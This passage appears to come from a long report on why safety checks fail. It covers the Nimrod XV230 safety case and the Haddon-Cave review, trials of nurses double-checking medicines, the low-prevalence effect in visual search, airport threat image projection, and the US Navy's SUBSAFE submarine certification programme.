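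The project team also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case, and it did not follow its own safety management plan. QinetiQ had a similar-sounding role but never clarified what it was supposed to do. The ministry could therefore assume that somebody independent was auditing the work, while QinetiQ could think it had only been asked for advice. Either could have settled the matter with a letter, but the project's manager was probably too junior to press the point, and QinetiQ was, in Haddon-Cave's words, "fundamentally lax and compliant".

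### What the crews could have corrected

Anyone who read the reports would have seen that work was unfinished, but might not have spotted the false statements, several of which looked reassuring. The Military Aviation Authority describes the most serious ones in its manual.

The safety case stated that a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but there was no such system there. It also stated that the hot-air duct was used only during engine start, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply the extra cooling system. It treated the hot-air ducting as insulated, but the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in some areas and was missing from some parts.

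The estimate for fuel leaks was just as wrong. The safety case estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. If that figure applied to a whole aircraft, 40 Nimrods flying day and night would have had a leak about once every three years. In 1988 the fleet had about 30. Crews also knew from experience that fuel could escape from the forward valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage, but the safety case did not identify this danger.

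Aircrew could have corrected the statement about the duct, and mechanics could have supplied the real figures for leaks. But nobody from RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The complete version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester. A reviewer who read every page but never left the office would still have been relying on BAE's description of the aircraft.

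Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and that the ministry would then have dealt with it, so that XV230 would not have been lost. A careful study would very likely have found the risk, given how much the crews knew. It is less certain that the ministry would have acted in time. It could have taken the simple precaution of suspending the Nimrods' in-flight refuelling, as it did after another leak in November 2007, when 14 people had already died. In 2004 that would have limited the aircraft's use in Afghanistan and Iraq, and somebody would have had to insist on it.

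### The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

The people working on the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw their task as documenting what they already knew. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an article on the review, cites Haddon-Cave's description of the result as an "archaeological" exercise, in which people gathered old design documents instead of doing a fresh analysis.

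This belief explains how experienced engineers could sign for unfinished work without thinking they were endangering anyone. To someone certain the aircraft is safe, an open hazard is just an incomplete form, and reading the reports closely is a waste of time. The signature became a rubber stamp. Because the same belief weakened the author's work and both checks on it, adding another reviewer who shared it would have helped little.

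It was also a poor inference from the aircraft's record. If a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years with a design flaw that destroys one aircraft every 300,000 flying hours on average, there is a 37 percent chance that the flaw will not destroy any aircraft in that time. A clean record rules out frequent disasters but is weak evidence against rare ones, which are the main reason to write a safety case.

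The Nimrod's 30 years of service were not all in the form it had in 2004. It had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about 15 years, it had begun to fly more intensively in the late 1990s, and its seals and insulation were ageing. The fleet had also lost aircraft before from other causes, including one whose crew had to ditch in the sea because of a fire they could not put out.

In November 2004 the duct for the cooling system burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still four months from completion, so there was time to re-examine the duct. But someone convinced that an aircraft is safe can take an incident that does no lasting harm as further proof that the aircraft is robust. Haddon-Cave saw the same habit in the history of Nimrod fuel leaks and called it the "normalization of deviance", a phrase best known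 from studies of the space shuttle accidents.

### A reviewer that was independent only in name

The failed check at Minot was a short physical task, and the shelter log showed that the team hadn't had time to do it properly. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so a skipped review is harder to detect. The Nimrod review looked complete because QinetiQ had attended the meetings and the ministry had an adviser's signature.

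QinetiQ was independent in the usual sense of being a separate company with its own staff and managers, but it took its view of the safety case from BAE's presentation and worked for the project team that wanted to accept the case. Its review was a primed check, so QinetiQ had almost no chance of noticing anything BAE left out of its slides. According to The Independent, Haddon-Cave said the company had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience".

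Haddon-Cave's own inquiry also depended on the organisation it was examining, because the ministry had lent it some staff. The London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance* nevertheless judged that the inquiry's conclusions, and its willingness to name people, left no doubt about its independence. Haddon-Cave interviewed witnesses and visited Kinloss, where ordinary servicemen and women told him about their concerns. In practice, the inquiry was much more independent than QinetiQ because it gathered its own evidence.

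A reviewer also needs the skill to find fault. The Military Aviation Authority's manual summarises a 2008 article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, who argued that organisations train people to write safety cases but often neglect the separate skill of criticising them. Kelly also warned about safety cases written after the design is final. By then, an honest assessment may lead to an expensive redesign or flight restrictions, so writers are tempted to make the best of whatever evidence they have. The Nimrod's safety case was an extreme example, written more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

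### Faults in other safety cases

Haddon-Cave thought much of this was typical of military safety cases, and listed a dozen common faults. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long, obscure documents, partly to justify their invoices and give the reports what he called a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They set out to prove that the aircraft was safe, when they should have asked how it might be unsafe. Afterwards the documents sat on shelves where crews could not use them.

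He also criticised audits for examining how people had produced a safety case instead of its contents. Such an audit can confirm that a meeting took place and that the right organisations attended and signed. The Nimrod's safety case could have done fairly well in such an audit, except that nobody had appointed a safety adviser.

Lord Cullen had heard evidence of similar faults in the rail industry during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash in London. One railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another said that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

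Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with front-line crews and mechanics playing a major part in writing them. This would have involved the people who knew about the fuel leaks, but it would have done less to counter the belief that the aircraft was safe, which crews who had flown it for years might well have shared.

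### Responsibility, and when the decline began

Haddon-Cave blamed individuals at all three organisations, but he also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he traced these to the government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The ministry's new logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. During the same period, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demand for Nimrods, and the old aircraft had to keep flying because their replacement was delayed.

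The ministry also removed several checks on the project team. It abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, ended full airworthiness audits, and removed a level of senior supervision directly above Baber, who told the inquiry that he had felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressure partly explained the failures of Baber and his wing commander, though he didn't think it excused them. The pressure is a weaker explanation for QinetiQ, which signed for reports it had not read even though it was not responsible for delivering the ministry's savings.

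BAE Systems and QinetiQ said little when the report came out. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE's statement that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. BAE was right in a narrow sense, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, but British and American accident investigators had confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's own inquiry. BAE's statement also does not address the criticism of the safety case, which would have been unfinished and wrong even if XV230 had never caught fire.

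The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, accepted the findings and apologised. Baber had already told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if his team had known what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the online forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

Some critics thought Haddon-Cave dated the decline too late. A campaigning web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the ministry was already running down its airworthiness system before 1998. It accuses him of ignoring earlier audits, as well as evidence from the RAF's Inspector of Flight Safety and the Chief of Defence Procurement, and of not telling readers that this material contradicted his dates.

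Haddon-Cave's own chapter gives this criticism some support. In July 1998 an RAF team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness reported low staffing, declining experience and poor morale, and said that flight safety surveys over the previous two years had found the same. These problems must therefore have begun before the logistics organisation and its savings target existed. This suggests that reversing the later cuts would not have been enough, though it doesn't prove a deliberate policy of running down airworthiness.

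Officials at the time dismissed the 1998 report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Their reaction helps explain why, a few years later, nobody thought to ask the crews at Kinloss about the safety case.

### The new regulator and the release to service

The ministry formed the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, and the Authority issued its main regulations in August 2011. Before the accident, the people who set the airworthiness rules had often belonged to the organisations that had to deliver aircraft and savings. The new regulator could write rules and audit project teams without being responsible for delivering aircraft or savings.

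Haddon-Cave had also wanted the regulator to take over the release to service, the formal authority for crews to fly a type of aircraft within stated limits. The government rejected this, so the decision stayed in the chain of command of the service chiefs, who also had to supply aircraft for operations. The Seventh Fleet's commander had been in much the same position when he decided whether uncertified ships could sail.

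There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the service chief, who is answerable for the crews' lives and knows how much a mission matters. A regulator that released an aircraft would also find it harder to criticise the release later, because it would be judging its own decision. But a service chief under pressure can accept a risk that an outsider would refuse. The arrangement therefore depends on the regulator being able to discover the risk and object effectively before the aircraft flies.

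The Authority's legal and organisational position has since become stronger. It now works under the charter of the Defence Safety Authority, which the Defence Secretary issues directly, and it regulates every aircraft on the military register, including those that civilians operate. This separates it from the commands that fly the aircraft, but not from the ministry, because the Defence Secretary is responsible for both.

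The Authority's own audits found that safety cases remained a problem. In its manual, the Authority reports that people still did not understand well how to develop and use a good one, especially while the ministry was buying a new aircraft. Many safety cases still collected evidence without a clear argument connecting it. When the ministry discovered a problem late, it often had to restrict what the aircraft could do in service.

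The Authority commissioned a study of these problems, which in October 2016 recommended that the regulator endorse safety cases at important stages of a programme and again before an aircraft joins the military register. The Authority accepted the recommendations. Endorsement before registration gives the regulator a say while the ministry can still change the design or delay the aircraft, even though the services control the release.

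The manual still uses the name "safety case" rather than Haddon-Cave's new term. It also requires the people accountable for the risk to life to show how they manage it, whereas he wanted the regulator to own a single risk case for each type of aircraft. The present arrangement is better in this respect, because a regulator that owned the document would be checking its own work.

Evidence on whether the reforms made flying safer is mixed. In 2016 the RAF grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious problems with their wiring and cabin cooling systems. At an engineering seminar the following year, speakers discussed poor wiring maintenance on the Sentry and its continued use of a flammable insulation material implicated in a fatal airliner fire in 1998. Aerossurance thought this raised doubts about progress since 2006, but praised what the Sentry's new airworthiness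 manager was doing. The old hazards had evidently survived the reforms, but this time an inspection found them before anyone died.

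## Experiments on paired checks and rare faults

The inquiries into Minot, Malmstrom, the Seventh Fleet and the Nimrod all began with a known failure and worked backwards. Investigators can explain how a fault got through this way, but they can't calculate what share of faults the checkers caught, because nobody knows how many the same people had stopped before. Hospital researchers have measured this share directly. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it, so researchers can plant errors in a simulated ward or observe nurses in a real one. Psychologists have run similar experiments on people who search X-ray images for weapons or tumours, which are rare in real searches.

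### A trial of independent pairs

Johanna Westbrook, who directs a health systems and safety research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, led a trial of whether double-checking works better when nurses really do it independently. Her team published it in March 2026. Westbrook writes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that nobody had tested this before.

The trial paired 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair prepared some sets of medicines with a single check and others with an independent double check, in random order. For an independent check, each nurse had to verify the drug, the dose and three other details separately. The researchers planted errors in the sets, which gave the nurses 640 chances to catch one.

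Pairs of nurses caught 77.7 percent of the errors, and nurses checking alone caught 66.3 percent. The gap is 11.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 17 percent. After statistical adjustment, the relative gain was 11 percent (rate ratio 1.11). The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted ratio runs from 1.01 to 1.21, so the true gain could be very small. Each set of medicines took about five minutes longer with two nurses.

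Two independent checkers who each catch 66.3 percent of errors would together miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11 percent, and catch about 89 percent. The real pairs missed twice as many. The table shows the same calculation by experience level, assuming that both members of a pair had similar experience.

| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught by pairs | Expected from two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
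| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

Pairing gave experienced nurses most of the benefit expected from independent checks but gave newer nurses none. Pairs of newer nurses did slightly worse than one working alone, although that difference could easily be chance.

### Dependence or less effort?

Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence predicts that two checkers like these would catch 77.5 percent, almost exactly the real figure. But the match doesn't confirm the formula, because the formula assumes that each nurse tries as hard in a pair as alone, and the trial suggests that many did not.

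The researchers looked for social loafing by comparing how many errors nurses caught alone with how many they caught as the first checker of two. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. This figure describes one nurse's performance, and pairs could still do better overall because the second nurse could catch what the first one missed. The effect was strongest among the newer nurses, whose detection rate was 26 percent higher alone than as first checker. If they caught 73 percent of errors alone, they caught roughly 58 percent when they knew that somebody would check after them.

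Loafing could explain the whole shortfall if each nurse in a pair caught about 53 percent of the errors instead of 66 percent. If loafing lowered each nurse's catch rate by only 10 percent, two nurses checking independently would still have caught about 84 percent of the errors, and something else must account for the rest of the shortfall.

One possible explanation is that some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose a lone nurse catches 93 percent of the easy errors and 40 percent of the hard ones, and that each kind makes up half the total. The average is still about 66 percent, but two nurses working independently will together catch only about 82 percent, because both tend to miss the hard errors. Adding a colleague with the same training does little about those errors. The nurses may also have influenced each other despite the instructions, for example if one looked confident.

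The trial can't fully separate loafing from errors that are hard for everybody to catch. It measured loafing only in the first checker, so nobody knows how much effort the second one made. A supervisor can reduce loafing by recording each person's catches separately, but errors that are hard for everybody to catch call for a different kind of evidence.

### What happens on a real ward

The nurses in the simulation checked independently because the researchers told them to. In an earlier study, Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in a Sydney hospital in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy described each step, included a flow chart and prohibited nurses from sharing details that could influence the checker.

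Nurses carried out some form of double check on more than 90 percent of these doses, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. Nearly all the rest were primed checks. An auditor counting signatures would have found excellent compliance. The nurses knew they were being observed, so they had good reason to follow the policy if they could.

The primed checks had no measurable benefit. The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are so high because they included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The comparison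 group was small, with only 231 doses that had no complete check, and nurses may have skipped the check when they thought a dose was simple. The study also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few.

For the other 1,577 doses a double check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The error rate for these doses was 29 per 100 with a check and 37 without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers thought nurses might be asking when they were unsure. A nurse who asks because of a specific doubt wants an answer and not just a second signature, which is mainly what nurses want when every dose requires one. But since the nurses chose which doses to have checked, the comparison can't prove that the checks caused the difference.

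### Why the checks become routine

For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues observed three children's wards in northern England for 230 hours. The rooms for preparing medicines were often too small for the staff who used them. In one, a computer on a trolley took up as much space as a person, so two nurses could hardly work there together. Nurses answered the door and the telephone while preparing drugs. Less experienced staff tended to prescribe and verify medicines while more experienced nurses gave them, so the checker was often the person less likely to recognise something unusual.

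Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found similar obstacles when they reviewed 14 studies from several countries. Nurses skipped or shortened checks when no second nurse was free, when they were busy or interrupted, or when they thought the risk was low. The review also cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Reminders, training and barcode audits got more nurses to do the checks, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent.

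*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, examined what staff did during a double check. The median participant verified one of the seven items to be checked. Slightly under half checked the dose, the item verified most often. Similarly, some crews at Minot took "verify" to mean accepting a colleague's word.

### Should hospitals keep the rule?

The wider evidence for double-checking medicines is thin. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) found 13 studies and rated three of them as good. One of those linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The literature could therefore show no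 benefit even if independent checks worked well.

Some results favour a second checker. In a randomised simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check noticed a planted error, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-check. These numbers are small, and most of the double-checking pairs still missed the error. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, but the researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

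Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks as a general rule and let nurses decide when they need one. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, its researchers saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) sets out a British study of whether hospitals can feasibly remove unnecessary checks.

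The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, argued in 2019 that the evidence justified independent double checks if hospitals used them judiciously. It recommends them for selected high-risk drugs and vulnerable patients, and warns against primed checks. Westbrook's team replied that the evidence did not support even this position.

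Neither side defends a primed check on every dose, but they differ on whether a hospital can make independent checks happen. The 2026 trial gives the Institute some support, because experienced nurses did much better in independent pairs. But the nurses who took part overwhelmingly said that such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, and the Sydney observations suggest they were right. Reserving independent checks for a few dangerous drugs would at least take much less of nurses' time.

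### What changes when the second checker sees the first result

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, separated the effect of working in a team from the effect of seeing a colleague's answer. In both experiments, volunteers searched 320 blurred images for a letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. They had to move a small sharpening tool over an image to see it clearly, so Cymek could measure how thoroughly each person searched.

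In the first experiment, some volunteers worked alone and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. Team members never saw a partner's results, and they searched as long and as thoroughly as the people working alone. Lone searchers found 40 percent of the targets. Pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 65 percent expected if the two searches were independent.

The two people in each pair worked unusually independently, though. Their computers weren't connected, and Cymek combined their scores afterwards. They were strangers, sat behind partitions and had no rank to defer to. The result shows what two people can achieve under these conditions, which few workplaces match.

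In the other experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then to stop, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the second inspectors' time. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors seems to have arisen because the first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their work, tried harder than usual.

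Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews found a larger drop in effort. Volunteers who were doing other tasks at the same time checked much less when they could see a very reliable partner's ratings. In a study of proofreading, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a reliable first reader, but not after a careless one. Loafing therefore seems most likely when the second checker is busy, can see the first result and has good reason to trust it. A military unit with an excellent record and too few people meets all three conditions.

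### Why people miss rare faults

Even a checker who works alone and tries hard is more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in images and varied how often one was present. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images had one and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

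Experts also miss more faults when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session. Harder cases can't explain the difference, because the images were the same.

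Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one. The effect was larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, so the average is probably too high, but the direction is well established.

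In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses in concentration.

A second searcher may not solve the problem. On the 2005 figures, two independent searchers would together miss 9 percent of rare targets, nearly as few as one person misses when looking for common ones. But Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that when Wolfe's team tested pairs in 2007, partners tended to miss the same targets. A later experiment found a benefit, so it is still unclear whether a second searcher helps. If rarity makes both people less willing to report a fault, it is a common cause of their misses, even if they never speak to each other.

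### Fictitious threats at airports

Airports have a standard way to make security officers see threats more often. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictitious. The officer then examines the bag again without the added image, so that the test can't hide a real weapon. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing the system to keep officers alert and record their responses.

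The system gives airports a running estimate of each checker's catch rate, which military units mostly lack. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million fictitious threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer who scored one standard deviation above average on the fictitious threats had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the real item than an average officer.

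The scores still overstated the officers' performance, because they found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the projected ones. Some projected images look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found visible flaws in 24 percent of the images they studied. Scores at the European airport also rose over the four years. The officers may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images. As at Malmstrom, the scores became less useful for distinguishing between people once nearly everyone scored well.

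Seeded faults can be used to raise a catch rate as well as measure it. The evidence that they raise it is good for faults that resemble the planted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they had students look for rare letters and added extra images that always had a target. In one experiment, the detection rate for the real targets rose from 68 to 76 percent. False alarms did not increase in any of the four.

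But when the students were looking for two different letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had been finding, which may explain the result. An organisation that always plants the same kind of fault may therefore train its checkers to find little besides that kind of fault.

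Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared double screening with a system in which one person saw each image and used the time saved to examine planted targets. Detection rose, but so did false alarms, and they found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. They tested only seven pairs in each experiment. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection at airports that used planted threats than at airports that did not. Those airports may differ in other ways, and detailed performance data are classified, so it is hard to know how much the planted threats contribute.

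### Planting faults in military checks

Reading the payload label on a missile is much like checking a drug label. Both are short, repetitive tasks with a right answer, which is almost always the expected one. The findings on primed checks and rare faults very probably apply to such tasks. They apply less directly to the review of a safety case, where a reviewer has to judge an argument and may be looking for something nobody has described before.

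The hospital results also don't justify abandoning the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, since none of these trials tested protection against sabotage. A hospital can reasonably judge a check by its effect on the average number of errors, but a nuclear unit has to worry about a single disaster. Even if a type of disaster never happened among 4,417 patients, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,500.

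Seeded faults would suit many military checks, but they would be harder to arrange than at an airport, where software can instantly delete a fictitious gun. If inspectors put a mislabeled missile in a shelter, somebody has to make certain that it never leaves the base. Inspectors would also have to vary the faults and make them resemble the dangerous ones. A missing signature on a form is easy to plant, but finding it would not have prepared the Minot crew to notice six warheads.

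Small samples are another difficulty. Buser and colleagues found that it takes about 100 projected threats to rank officers even roughly, and several hundred to rank them well. A unit that ferries missiles every other week for eight months makes about 17 flights, too few to measure small differences between its crews.

The unit could, however, detect a rubber stamp quickly. A checker who catches 90 percent of faults has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three planted faults in a row, provided that the faults are of ordinary difficulty and the misses are independent. To learn whether both checkers are working, the unit would have to record what each one found before they talked. If it records only whether the pair caught the fault, one checker's catches can hide the fact that the other never looks.

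## SUBSAFE: keeping submarine safety checks independent

The US Navy has certified its submarines under a safety programme called SUBSAFE since 1963 and has never lost a certified submarine. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office controlled the programme's technical requirements, explained it to Congress in the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, gave it a chapter in *Engineering a Safer World* as an example of a safety programme that works. Both sources are more reliable on the programme's rules than on how well people follow them, because Sullivan was describing his own organisation and Leveson relied partly on information from people close to SUBSAFE.

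### The loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963, USS Thresher, then the most advanced American submarine, sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic with 129 people aboard. Investigators never established the exact cause. The Navy believes a pipe joint gave way and flooded the engine room, and that spray short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

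Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the submarine. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard. If the other joints were similar, more than 400 were substandard in total, or over 200 after a generous allowance for chance. The Navy had this result and still let Thresher go to sea. Investigators also found that records of other work on the submarine were incomplete or missing.

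The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking and issued its requirements that December.

### A narrow scope and recorded evidence

SUBSAFE covers only the submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson argues that this limit makes the extra rigour more practical and easier to accept. It also prevents a common fault in military safety cases, where trivial hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones.

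Within this scope, the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning a statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. Examples include weld records and pressure-test forms, which the worker signs. If the record is missing, the Navy can't certify the work, however good it was. The Navy does not use probability estimates to certify submarines, because people usually can't verify them.

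### Who can stop a submarine

Leveson calls the division of power among three offices the cornerstone of SUBSAFE. The programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. A separate technical authority sets the standards and decides which design options are acceptable, and the manager can choose only from those. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE, audits the work and can challenge the other two.

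The technical authority also decides whether to grant waivers, so the manager who needs a submarine finished on time can't excuse a part that fails the standard. In the Seventh Fleet, by contrast, the commander could accept a ship's expired certificate.

When the work is complete, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Both representatives must agree, and either can stop the process over an unresolved concern. The official must also discuss any dissenting opinions. According to Leveson, the arrangement works only because top leaders support it when managers complain that the requirements will make them miss their targets.

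The offices were not fully independent, at least in 2003. The technical representative and the safety office both belonged to the Navy's Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certified submarines after major overhauls. They could resist a programme manager, but would have found it harder to resist their own superior.

### A hull valve from design to service

A valve that controls the flow of seawater through the hull would go through the following stages.

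| Stage | Who produces what | Who has to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Designers produce drawings and specifications | Technical authority |
| Casting | Foundry certifies tests of the metal | Shipyard, when the part arrives |
| Installation and testing | Shipyard workers sign records of welding, assembly and pressure tests | Independent reviewers and the Navy's local supervising office |
| Sea trials | Programme manager assembles the evidence for the whole submarine | Technical authority, safety office and certifying official |
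| Unrestricted service | Programme manager adds the results of the trials | The same three, in a second review |
| Later repairs | Repair crew signs for the work and new tests | The people who authorise and certify the repair |

Before welding the valve, the welder has to qualify in that specific procedure. The shipyard also calibrates its torque wrenches and gauges. Like custody by serial number, the qualification and calibration records tie each signature to a particular object, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine.

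Certification doesn't last unless the Navy maintains it. Whenever a crew works on a system within SUBSAFE's scope, the people who authorise, perform and test the work must sign for it. The Navy also inspects critical parts at set intervals for wear and ageing. Those inspections are the technical basis for letting a submarine keep diving to its full depth, and headquarters tracks them so that none is missed.

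### Outside auditors and yearly training

Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, auditors examine a sample of the work and the evidence for it. In other audits, auditors review whole organisations, including shipyards, contractors and the Navy's headquarters, and watch some of the work in progress. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80 percent of them from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from headquarters.

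These auditors know the work and have no stake in the schedule of the shipyard they visit. But they have had similar training, so they may overlook the same things, and they know that people from this shipyard may one day audit theirs. They also start by assuming that the facility is following the rules, and they expect it to help. The aim is to make submarines safer without grading or blaming individuals. People therefore have less reason to hide mistakes than missile crews had during their inspections, but this approach is a poor way to catch someone deliberately hiding something.

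Everyone who does SUBSAFE work at headquarters, from apprentices to admirals, attends training every year. They watch a film about Thresher, listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and review recent faults. The training is meant to counter the complacency that a long clean record encourages.

Admiral Walt Cantrell told Leveson that sceptical visitors from NASA picked a sailor at random and asked about SUBSAFE. The sailor, a machinist's mate, explained it completely and correctly. Picking at random was a better test than meeting people the Navy had chosen, but the visitors tested only one sailor, and the story comes from an admiral who was proud of the result.

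### What the loss record can prove

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963 (Leveson lists 15), or one every three years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 16 more between 1964 and 2010, but it lost only one, a drop too large for chance to explain. That submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

But losses had begun to fall before SUBSAFE. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list came after the Second World War, in 1949, 1958 and 1963. Adding Scorpion makes four losses in the 65 years from 1946 to 2010. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, there would still be about a 7 percent chance that at least three of the four happened in the first 18 years. The before-and-after comparison also favours SUBSAFE because the earlier period ends with the disaster that led to the programme.

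The submarines changed too. Thresher was the first nuclear submarine the Navy lost, so all the earlier losses were older types. After Thresher sank, the Navy added levers for closing seawater valves from a central position and redesigned the system for emptying the ballast tanks. The loss record can't separate the effect of this equipment from that of independent checks.

Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate when it sank because the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, had approved a shortened overhaul and postponed the required inspections. The Navy was under Cold War pressure to return submarines to service quickly, and SUBSAFE's own demands had made some parts scarce. The most likely cause of the sinking was the explosion of one of Scorpion's own torpedoes, which SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent, so the loss is weak evidence about the programme's technical value.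 But postponing the inspections showed that a senior commander could set the programme aside when he needed submarines.

More direct evidence comes from a collision in January 2005, when USS San Francisco struck an underwater mountain head-on. The impact killed one crew member and badly damaged the bow, but the hull did not flood, the emergency ballast system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. Equipment within SUBSAFE's scope worked in the kind of emergency it was meant for, though one accident can't show whether a submarine with less rigorous checks would also have survived.

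### The lapses of the mid-1980s

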